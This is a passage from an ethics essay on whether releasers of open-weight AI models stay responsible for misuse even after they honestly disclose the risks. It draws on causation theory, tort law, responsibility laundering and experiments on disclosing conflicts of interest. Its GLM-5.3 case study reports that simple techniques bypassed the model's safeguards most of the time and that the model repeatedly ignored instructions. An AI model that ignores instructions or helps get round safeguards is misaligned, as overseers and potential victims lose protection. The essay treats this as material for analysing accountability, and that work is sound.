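Other evidence suggests that a single release may make little difference. Grok, xAI's chatbot, runs as a hosted service, so its users do not need any weights. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days after a one-click editing feature launched. If the tools that Civitai removed did move to 4chan, restricting one source may push people towards another.

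Critics can point to a jump in new deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found in August 2024, the month Flux came out. On the reasoning above, Flux should have added little, because Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years. By December, users were uploading almost 2,400 deepfake models a month to Civitai, and 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons there depicted real people. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the jump, because uploads were already growing and the methods for making add-ons were improving. But a releaser cannot assume that its model adds nothing just because another one exists. Flux also differs from Grok in that its releaser cannot switch off a feature in copies people have already downloaded, as a company can on its own service.

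Small additions can also accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers warned. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten releases makes sexual fakes 5 percent more common than the release before. Each company can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have increased the number of fakes by about 63 percent. A fair comparison would therefore consider the cumulative effect of a series of similar releases, as well as which models are available today.

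### The same release with a different model card

Suppose two companies run the same tests and publish identical image models, but only one warns in its model card that people could use the model to make sexual fakes. If a man uses either model to make fakes of a woman, she can ask the company what the model was for, whether it could have been made less dangerous, and how much it added to what he could already do. The company that disclosed the risk was more honest with the public, and its model card may have helped some careful deployers, but the disclosure doesn't give the company better answers to her questions.

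Now suppose both companies publish the candid card, but only one filtered sexual images out of the training data. The man might have succeeded anyway by fine-tuning, but the company that filtered can tell Ruth that it made the abuse harder. The other company has to explain why it did not filter the images, which is more difficult because it predicted the abuse.

The releaser in Karim's case has a stronger defense. It published a general-purpose language model with more ordinary uses than it could have tested, and it clearly warned the firm, which was able to act on the warning. That warning is part of the releaser's defense to Karim because it was a sensible precaution against a careless deployer. If the releaser later learned that firms were ignoring the warning and rejecting thousands of qualified people, it would need to do more to protect future applicants.

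## Whether the deployer's or misuser's choice relieves the releaser

A defender of the disclosure argument can admit that Ruth and Karim have complaints but argue that those complaints are against somebody other than the releaser. On this view, Ruth should blame the man who made the fake and Karim should blame the haulage firm, because the man and the firm decided what to do with the model and knew, or could easily have learned, what might follow. This revised premise is much easier to believe than the original, since it gives both victims someone to hold responsible.

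### When a free choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Most people would say the stranger caused the forest fire. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say the smoker caused it. Hart and Honoré concluded that we do not usually trace the cause of harm back past a free, deliberate and informed act by somebody who meant to exploit the situation.

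The man who made the fake of Ruth acted deliberately, like the stranger with the petrol. The haulage firm never meant to reject good applicants, and carelessness does not break the causal chain as easily. The principle therefore protects the releaser best in Ruth's case, where the model card did nothing for the victim. The man knew without a model card that he was making a sexual picture of a woman who had not agreed to it, so his choice would have been just as free and informed if the releaser had published no warnings. If his choice clears the releaser, it does so whether or not the releaser disclosed the risks.

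Hart and Honoré also recognised that some duties exist to guard against other people's wrongdoing. In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. So the man's free choice clears the releaser only if the releaser had no duty to guard against choices like his. The decorator's duty came from his job, but people can have such duties to strangers too, so the releaser may have one to Ruth despite never agreeing to do anything for her. For example, a pharmacist who leaves a box of opioids on a park bench cannot put all the blame on whoever takes it.

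### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, defends a newer version of the idea in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He asks who could still have prevented the harm. Model developers control training, testing and release. The people who build a product control what data and tools the model can reach, and which of its actions need a person's approval. Users control deliberate misuse. Buytaert thinks the Drupal project would not be responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the fraudster used its code.

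Buytaert's principle applies well to the haulage firm, which could have had a person check every rejection. But it does not relieve the releaser of responsibility, because he explicitly holds developers responsible for the decision to release. He also accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible, so his principle requires the most of a releaser before it publishes.

One of his own examples shows why a later choice doesn't always relieve an earlier actor of responsibility. In many American states, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then drives and hurts someone. Although the customer chose to drive and the bar had no control over the car, it could have refused him another drink. A sign warning customers not to drive would be a poor defence if the barman could see that the customer could hardly stand. The comparison is hard on releasers in one respect,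 because they usually can't observe their users as a barman can.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. He excludes ordinary fraud and abuse from "catastrophic", so what happened to Ruth would not qualify. That is a sensible limit on governments, but a company can act wrongly even when the state doesn't have a good enough reason to stop it.

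### Why blame is not a fixed sum

*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* is a short set of rules that the computer scientist Keith Miller and other members of an ad hoc committee began publishing in 2010. Under the rules, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are responsible for its foreseeable effects, along with the people who knowingly use it. The committee added that this responsibility is not zero-sum, so nobody's share shrinks simply because more people are involved. The revised argument is tempting partly because people instead think of blame as a fixed amount, with none left for the releaser if the man who made the fake takes all of it.

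Ordinary cases support this. If two nurses are supposed to check a dose and both skip the check, neither is only half to blame for the patient's death. A caretaker who sells a burglar the key to a flat does not become less guilty when the police catch the burglar. Compensation is different because the victim has one set of losses, which a court may have to divide among the people responsible. Courts often do this in percentages, which can make it look as though they are dividing the blame too.

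Under Miller's rule, the releaser cannot subtract the man's blame from its own, but the rule does not show that the releaser had any blame. The firm that made the man's laptop also contributed to the fake, and nobody would blame it. Foreseeability does not distinguish the two companies, since laptop makers also know that some customers will commit crimes. A critic has to explain what makes the releaser's contribution wrongful.

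### Complicity

Theories of complicity aim to explain when helping a wrongdoer is itself wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz focuses on people who intentionally take part in a shared project, such as the lookout in a robbery. The releaser is not the man's accomplice in this sense, because it had no part in his plan and its usage policy forbade what he did.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for complicity. They think people can be complicit if they knowingly contribute to a wrong, even if they do not want it to happen. They discuss the refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide, where aid agencies fed hungry families but also fed the killers who controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin think the good done through such complicity can sometimes justify it, but that those who are complicit still have to answer for it.

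An agency that knows some of its rice reaches killers, but not which sacks, is a better model of an open-weight release. A releaser may be certain that some people will abuse its model without knowing who they are. That ignorance weakens its connection to any one crime, but not to the overall level of abuse. A warning does not reduce this kind of complicity, just as the agency would still have to justify sending the rice if it published an honest estimate of how much the killers take.

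### Handing dangerous things to other people

Under the law of negligent entrustment, as stated in section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who supplies a thing can be liable if he knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. If you lend your car to a drunk friend, telling him to drive carefully is no defence, and it shows that you were aware of the danger.

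The difficulty for Ruth is that the releaser did not know about the man. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 faced a similar obstacle when they sued the companies that made and sold the killer's rifle. They argued that selling such rifles to civilians at all was negligent entrustment, because some civilians were bound to misuse them. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected this theory because negligent entrustment depends on what a supplier has reason to know about the particular person it supplies. But the court let the families pursue a separate claim that the companies had marketed the rifle for illegal violence.

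This gives a releaser only a limited moral excuse. It doesn't know its users because it chose to distribute its model without screening anyone. For most models that choice is reasonable, since checking every downloader would exclude many harmless people and achieve little. But the more dangerous a model is, the less reasonable it is to supply it to strangers. A chemical company may sell bleach to anyone, but it cannot send nerve agent precursors to anonymous customers and then excuse itself by saying it didn't know who they were. In a parallel to the marketing claim in *Soto*, a company that advertises its image model as "uncensored" has less ground to blame its users than one that tried to discourage abuse.

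### Two machines without their guards

New York's highest court has decided two cases in which somebody removed the manufacturer's guard from a machine after its sale. In each, a 17-year-old worker lost a hand or the use of it.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the court ruled for the manufacturer of a moulding machine that a buyer had altered. Robinson's employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate so that plastic beads moulded onto cord could pass through, and Robinson's hand went through the hole. The court held that the manufacturer had sold a safe machine and was not responsible for the employer's destruction of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

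Luis Liriano was injured while feeding meat into a grocery shop's grinder that had no guard and no warning against using it without one. The manufacturer, Hobart, knew that many customers removed the guards, and it had put warnings on its newer grinders. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court decided that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn even when *Robinson* protects it from a claim about its design. Designing a guard that nobody can remove may be impractical, but adding a warning costs little. The jury had assigned Hobart 5 percent of the responsibility and the employer 95 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. It reasoned that although everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, a warning could have told Liriano that guards existed and that he need not work without one.

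The rulings may not protect a releaser even if it supplies a model with safeguards and warns, as Hobart should have, that people can remove them. *Robinson* protects makers whose products are safe until somebody alters them. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go to trial because the maker might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. An open-weight model is more like that forklift than the moulding machine, since releasers publish weights partly so that people can alter them.

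Robinson's employer also knew that it was cutting a hole in the gate, whereas a deployer may not notice that its fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. Standard evaluations often miss the damage, as Özcan and colleagues point out. A firm that wants to behave well would therefore benefit from a warning to retest the model after every change, just as Liriano could have benefited from a label advising him to ask for a guard.

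It does not work against the man in Ruth's case. Both employers were careless about safety, but neither wanted an injury, whereas the man removed the safeguard because it was stopping him from doing what he wanted.

### What an admission proves

When a releaser writes that users can easily remove the safeguards, a careful deployer learns not to rely on them, but the statement is also proof that the releaser expected people to remove them. Hobart's warnings on its newer meat grinders counted against the company in the same way, because they showed that it knew customers were removing the safety guards from older ones.

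The releaser has to answer for what it knew, whether or not it wrote it down, so holding the admission against it does not punish honesty. Leaving the admission out of the model card would make that knowledge slightly harder to prove and deprive deployers of useful advice.

The admission also limits which precautions a releaser can claim credit for. A releaser that says an amateur can switch off the refusals in an afternoon cannot tell Ruth that the refusals protected her from someone determined to do so. The refusals may still have deterred a few impulsive users, but the releaser needs a more durable precaution, such as filtered training data, against the rest.

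### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

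The Chinese financial newspaper *Securities Times* (证券时报) describes Z.ai's three layers of protection in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* (2026). One blocked abusive requests before they reached the model, another checked a task's purpose while the model worked on it, and the third was the model's training to refuse. Z.ai said openly at the launch that only the refusal training would still work once the weights were public.

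People who downloaded the model learned less from its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). In it, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and reported its test scores in detail. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within the longer time limit, compared with 39 for its predecessor. The card has no section on misuse or the limits of the safeguards, and it does not mention that deployers would have to replace two missing layers. Z.ai also described the cyber capability as "emergent", although Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

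The licence did little to prevent misuse. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it expressly permits fine-tuning and requires a security review only from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. That requirement is unlikely to apply to a criminal gang. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, had no such requirement, and people had downloaded it more than 440,000 times by 2 September.

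CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had already described the previous model's safeguards and security as mixed in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so Z.ai had reason to examine GLM-5.3 closely. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

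The evidence of strong capabilities does not depend on Anthropic, however. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had found for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had told downloaders much the same in the model card, so it can hardly be accused of hiding the model's capabilities.

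The *Securities Times* article on Anthropic's findings repeats what Z.ai said about its protections in August but contains no new reply from the company. The August statement is a fair answer to the charge that Z.ai concealed that protection would weaken after release. It does not explain why two weeks of testing were enough, or why the remaining safeguard was adequate for a public release.

A fuller model card would have helped some deployers. In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. A software company that knew this could require a person's approval before the model changes a live database. If Z.ai had listed the two missing layers in the card, the company would also have known to build its own. Buytaert assigns these decisions to product builders, who can make them well only if they know what the model lacks.

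Fuller disclosure would not have restrained a criminal. A published bypass rate might even have encouraged him, though he could have found the weakness himself by trying a few requests. To make his work harder, Z.ai would have had to strengthen the model's safeguards, reduce its hacking ability or keep the weights private for longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

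Unlike Ruth, potential victims of hacking can often act on a warning. A hospital that learns attackers will soon have a better tool can update its software and disconnect old machines. Z.ai gave defenders two weeks' notice, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that the company also launched a service for finding vulnerabilities in code. By mid-September, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and operations. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders as well as attackers.

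Two weeks is very little time for a hospital with hundreds of old devices and a small technical staff. Anthropic had given selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview about five months before it reported on GLM-5.3, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a gang uses GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital that could not update its systems in time, the gang is fully to blame, but the hospital's patients can still ask Z.ai why it did not wait longer. Z.ai might reply that the gang could have used another model, or that a longer delay would have left other hospitals without a cheap way to find their own weaknesses. Either could be a good answer if the evidence supports it, regardless of what Z.ai wrote in the model card.

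## When a caveat becomes responsibility laundering

Responsibility laundering means obscuring one's own part in an outcome by routing it through another person, process or document. The obvious objection to applying the term to a releaser that honestly describes a danger is that it seems to have hidden nothing, whereas a money launderer hides where the cash came from.

The objection fails because a releaser has to be open about more than the danger. People who suffer harm may also want to know why the company published the model, and a true caveat can leave that question unanswered or suggest that somebody else should answer it.

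### The chair and the committee

Rubel and colleagues call the wrong "agency laundering" and illustrate it with an imaginary university department. The chair controls the curriculum and wants to abolish courses on phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. She could do it herself, but she doesn't want to face the angry phlogiston specialists, so she hands the decision to a committee that she knows wants to abolish the courses. When people complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

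Her reply is true, because the committee did decide. It is misleading because she arranged the result, and colleagues who are entitled to her reasons now question the committee instead. On this account, people launder their agency if all of the following hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They ensure that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. They present what that person or thing does as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
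4. By doing so, they obscure the extent of their own causal part.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

Delegation is not always laundering, even when the result is predictable. Rubel and colleagues imagine another chair who also dislikes the courses and knows that any full committee would vote against them. She appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. She only has to explain why she formed the committee, and she can do so honestly.

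Many releasers would compare themselves to this democratic chair. They publish weights because they think people should decide for themselves how to use AI. That may be a sincere and good reason, but it is a reason for publishing, so a releaser that relies on it has to be willing to state and defend it.

### Lying, ethics washing and responsibility gaps

Laundering usually misleads people, but it doesn't have to involve a lie, as the chair's true reply shows. A liar can also remain answerable, since everyone still knows whom to question if a company invents its safety results. For Rubel and colleagues, the deeper wrong in laundering is that it stops people from demanding the launderer's reasons.

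Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look more responsible than one is. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. One thought that terms such as "responsible AI" could only help a company win customers, and another suspected that executives used "ethical AI" as a buzzword. A company can exaggerate its virtues this way and still accept that it must answer for its products. A developer who uploads a model with a note that users bear all responsibility may be laundering responsibility without claiming any virtue.

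A responsibility gap exists if a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible for it. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this can happen with machines that keep learning during use, because nobody has enough control over what they do. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning to move around a new home. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but point out that somebody made and sold the toy, perhaps without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer then blamed the unpredictability of machine learning, it would be using the supposed gap to launder its own responsibility. An open-weight releaser may likewise be unable to predict what a stranger's fine-tuned copy will do, but it can still explain why it published the weights.

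### Three voice models

In another invented example, three companies publish equally capable models that can copy a voice from a short recording. Each company knows that fraudsters will use its model to impersonate people's relatives. Elsie, a pensioner, sends £4,000 to a fraudster who sounds like her grandson.

| Company | What it wrote in the model card |
|---|---|
| Alder | "This model could be misused. Please use it responsibly." |
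| Birch | "Anyone can copy a voice from ten seconds of audio. In our tests, 38 of 50 listeners mistook the copy for the speaker. Fraudsters will exploit this. We published the model because people who are losing their speech need to run it at home, and because free models could already copy voices nearly as well. We considered supplying it only through clinics, but too many patients would have missed out." |
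| Cedar | The same test results and warning about fraud as Birch, followed by: "Responsibility for any use of this model now lies wholly with its users." |

Each company is morally responsible for its release, because it chose to publish and foresaw the fraud. It therefore has to explain that decision, whether or not publishing was wrong. Publishing weights means handing a model to strangers, so each company also ensured that other people would help cause what followed.

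Each company also attributes morally relevant qualities to those strangers. Alder implies that they will behave well if asked. Birch describes some as patients with a serious need and admits that others are criminals. Cedar treats its users as fit to take over all responsibility, although it has just predicted that some will commit fraud.

The first difference is that Birch does not obscure its own part. It writes that it expected fraud, published anyway and rejected an alternative, so Elsie has an account she can dispute. She might argue that a delay of a few months would have given banks time to prepare, or that the older models were much less convincing. Birch may have been wrong to publish, but it has not laundered its responsibility.

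Alder is harder to judge. Its card's wording conceals how much Alder knew and directs attention to users, but a hurried developer could write the same two sentences without meaning to avoid questions. Such warnings are often interchangeable. Rao and colleagues found that developers phrase risks in different ways but tend to cover similar ground. Much depends on how Alder responds when Elsie complains. The card was merely a poor warning if Alder explains why it published the model, but Alder is laundering responsibility if it replies only that it asked people to use the model responsibly.

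Cedar has a reasonable defence. It put its name on the model and admitted that fraudsters would use it, so it has hardly concealed that it helped to make the fraud possible. It denies being responsible, but it does so publicly, so anyone can challenge the denial.

That defence works if people do challenge it. But Cedar's card describes much of what fraudsters will do and leaves out what Cedar could have done instead. If Elsie, her bank and the newspapers all accept that only the fraudster has to answer, nobody will ask Cedar about delays, clinics or safer designs. Cedar will then have obscured its part and avoided accounting for it, so it meets all five conditions. The accurate test results make this more likely, because a company that is frank about the danger may also seem trustworthy about responsibility, much as illegal cash seems legitimate when a money launderer mixes it with the takings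 of a real business.

### True about the risk, misleading about the choice

A releaser who writes "There is a risk that fraudsters will use this model" may be able to write, just as truthfully, "We chose to publish a model that fraudsters will use." The first sentence leaves out the releaser's decision, so the risk sounds like something that users must prepare for and nobody decided to create.

Rubel and colleagues discuss a similar case at Uber. Uber used its app to tell drivers when it expected high demand to push up fares. If enough drivers responded, supply met demand and the higher fares could disappear. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had said of such fares that "the market is setting the price". Supply and demand did affect the fares, but Uber had designed the pricing system and used the prospect of higher pay to attract drivers. Drivers who arrived to find ordinary fares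 were entitled to an explanation from Uber.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, criticise the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is accurate, but they object that it makes checking the user's job and leaves out OpenAI's decision to offer a product that states its errors confidently. They accept that users have duties too, and that courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI. Their criticism is weaker where no available design would prevent the errors, since a company may then be able to do little besides warn users, though it would still have to explain why the product was worth offering.

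This way of writing is also common outside companies. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research on generative AI in higher education, observes that the phrase "responsibly using GenAI" gives duties to users while omitting the provider's choices. Developers and vendors were the least visible group in that research. Widder and Nafus noticed that engineers often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. One said his data "was taken from official available sources", without saying who chose it.

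Z.ai's wording in the GLM-5.3 model card was more consequential. The company called the model's hacking ability "emergent", although it had reportedly trained the model to hack. Someone who relied on the card would know how dangerous the model was but might think the danger had arisen by itself.

### From software licences to the AI supply chain

The worry is older than open-weight models. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits all four. Three of them are that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to know whom to blame, that developers treat bugs as inevitable, and that people blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum called the fourth "ownership without liability". Software companies were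 strengthening their property rights while using licences to deny liability for harm, so victims bore the losses from software that the companies profited from.

Companies may make promises in their advertising that they then disclaim. *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Barakat, 2009) found that nearly all the software sellers it sampled made express warranties on their websites and also used disclaimers.

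Open-weight models fit only half of Nissenbaum's description. A company that publishes a model under a permissive licence gives up much of what ownership normally brings, though it may still gain customers or influence. Some hosted services also pair rights with responsibility. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of service for AI coding tools, found that several providers give users rights to the output while making them responsible for how they use it. GitHub, for example, makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Such terms may be fair to a programmer who can check the code, but giving users rights over a product does not mean that they made the decisions that created its risks.

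Cooper and colleagues add that companies can now scapegoat the user, as people once scapegoated the computer. A company does this if it blames misuse when its own interface or product description was unclear or misleading. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A precise model card makes this harder because users can learn from it what the product cannot do.

Widder and Nafus studied how accountability gets lost among the teams and companies that contribute parts to an AI product. The engineers they interviewed consistently acknowledged possible harms but thought addressing them was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment and learns that a customer has used it for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus took this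 as his sincere view of how the industry works, not an excuse.

His sincerity raises the question of whether people can launder their agency without intending to. Rubel and colleagues leave this open, but their definition seems to allow it. If everyone in a supply chain honestly believes that responsibility lies with the next company, a victim may never get an explanation, even though nobody planned to withhold one. Those engineers deserve less blame than the scheming chair, even though the victim is no better off.

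Widder and Nafus did their interviews before most of today's open-weight models came out, but Tang and colleagues found similar attitudes in more recent interviews with people who publish generative models. One developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to make clear that "we just provide the files". Another wanted a broad licence under which a model's owner would take no responsibility for anything people did with it. He said documentation prevented no risks and he could not control who abused his model. Tang and colleagues think general-purpose models have made the problem worse, because developers who cannot anticipate every use may not feel responsible for how people use their models.

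Widder and Nafus suggest that model cards may appeal to developers partly because declaring a risk seems to settle the matter. One company had a contractor write its first model card. A card is unlikely to explain the decision to release a model if nobody who made that decision helps to write it. Widder and Nafus would prefer a card that people keep adding to as they discover new problems, which would make it harder for a releaser to treat the matter as settled at publication.

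### Whether the charge punishes honesty

Defenders of disclosure reply that accusing companies of laundering responsibility punishes the honest ones and spares the silent ones. Cedar published detailed test results and faces a serious accusation, whereas a company that uploaded the same model with an empty card would give critics nothing to attack. The evidence supports part of this reply. Some developers Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided documenting appropriate uses because they feared becoming accountable for misuse. Developers who were unsure how much to say typically disclosed very little.

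Candour can also prevent laundering. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such use. Rubel and colleagues regard Facebook's response as laundering, because it directed attention to the algorithm and away from the company's decision to run the system with so little supervision. A releaser whose model card predicted a misuse could not claim that it had never anticipated it.

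Critics should therefore judge silence more harshly than Cedar's card. The silent company gave Elsie neither a warning nor an explanation, and it deserves blame for that whether or not "laundering" is the right word. But Cedar would be just as candid if it deleted the sentence about users and kept every test result.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes a similar position on another kind of warning. The paper argues that the reasoning a language model writes out is not reliable evidence of how the model works. It acknowledges that developers could use this finding to disclaim responsibility for misleading outputs, but defends the warning because it lets users decide how much to trust a model. It also holds that the warning should not absolve developers.

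The defenders have a stronger case with standard licences. A volunteer who publishes a model under the MIT licence may only want to avoid a lawsuit she could not afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, but the volunteer has tried to limit only her liability. She would be laundering responsibility if, when asked why she published the model, she merely pointed to the licence.

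### A test for caveats

A fair test is whether the document leaves the releaser answerable for the decision to release. A critic can judge this from the wording, without guessing at anyone's motives.

A Wisconsin court case shows how warnings can be given without laundering responsibility. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis referred to his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's Supreme Court required reports containing such scores to carry warnings about the scores' limitations. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to support any use of a score with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues think these rules prevent laundering because the judge remains responsible for the sentence. The warnings alone would not have achieved that, since a judge could have repeated them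 and still blamed the score for the sentence.

Cooper and colleagues ask of any system of accountability who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For a model card, this gives four questions:

- Who decided to publish the weights?
- Why did they publish despite the risks, and which alternatives did they reject?
- Can people who never downloaded the model, such as Elsie, demand an answer?
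- What will the releaser do if the harm is worse than it expected?

Birch answers the first two questions and could answer the others by adding a public complaints address and promising to review its decision before publishing another version. Alder answers none of them. Cedar tells Elsie to take every question to a fraudster she cannot find.

OpenAI did fairly well with gpt-oss. It explained how its tests for biological and cyber misuse contributed to the decision to release, so outsiders can examine that reasoning and disagree with it. Without that explanation, its remark that other parties would make their own decisions about safety could have sounded like Cedar's disclaimer.

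A company could still pass the test dishonestly, by publishing for commercial reasons and making up a nobler explanation afterwards. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge in Loomis's case might likewise have found reasons to fit the score. Specific claims are harder to fake than general ones. If Birch did consider supplying its model through clinics, it should be able to say which clinics it approached, when, and why it gave up the idea.

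## Whether disclosing risks leads to riskier releases

Planning an honest model card might make a company more willing to release a dangerous model. If so, Elsie could be worse off than if the company had never meant to warn anyone, and disclosure would add to the harm as well as failing to answer her complaint. Experiments and release records can help show whether planning to disclose risks has this effect.

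One possible cause is moral licensing, the tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after doing something good. Staff at Cedar, the company that predicted fraud and then declared its users wholly responsible, might feel so honest for having disclosed the danger that they drop a plan to delay the release until banks have prepared for it.

The other cause is strategic and doesn't depend on feeling virtuous. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing is worth 15 points to Cedar and carries a 20 percent chance of a fraud scandal. Cedar would lose 60 points in blame from a scandal if it had given no warning, but only 40 if it had. Waiting for the banks would lose Cedar 5 points and halve the chance of a scandal. Without a warning, waiting reduces expected blame by 6 points, so Cedar waits. With a warning, the reduction is only 4 points, so Cedar publishes at once. If publishing were worth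 only 10 points, Cedar would publish the model only if it could give a warning.

### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence that disclosure can make people behave worse comes from research on conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains by giving bad advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paired advisers with people estimating the value of coins in a jar. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

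The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers closely examined six jars of money, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and made their own estimate. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

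| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimators' average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |

Advisers also gave a private estimate, which earned them a bonus if it was accurate. Those with a conflict of interest exaggerated above their private estimate by $3.32 on average when the conflict was not disclosed and by $7.10 when it was. Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate was close to the true average only because people tend to undervalue jars of coins. Their individual guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who were not told of the conflict, and they earned less, although the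 fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain also reports a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of about $236,000 without disclosure and about $255,000 with it. A later direct replication again found that disclosure made the advice more biased but had little or no effect on the estimates.

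Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers might have felt licensed to mislead someone who had been warned, or might have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up studies that tested both explanations. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed, because some advisers held back for fear that people would ignore them if they obviously exaggerated. The evidence for licensing was stronger, since participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing the conflict. But people may not behave in line with such judgments.

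Deliberate exaggeration also differs from Cedar's strategy. The advisers wanted to keep their influence over a sceptical client, whereas Cedar wants people to blame it less. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a caveat reduces the blame for publishing.

### Experiments with different results

Other researchers have found that disclosure makes little difference to how advisers behave. In a financial advice experiment in *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure and Vertical Relationships* (Chen and Richardson, 2019), a conflict of interest led advisers to recommend the wrong asset, and disclosing the conflict did not noticeably change what they did. A companion experiment with 65 pairs of advisers and clients found neither licensing nor deliberate exaggeration, and disclosure harmed the adviser rather than the client.

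The setting may explain some of the disagreement. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminded advisers of what people expected of them, which could reduce bias where the norm was to put clients first and increase it where the norm was to look after oneself. Open-weight releases have no settled norm of either kind, so the effect of writing a caveat may depend on whether a developer's colleagues think their job is only to provide the files or regularly delay releases for safety.

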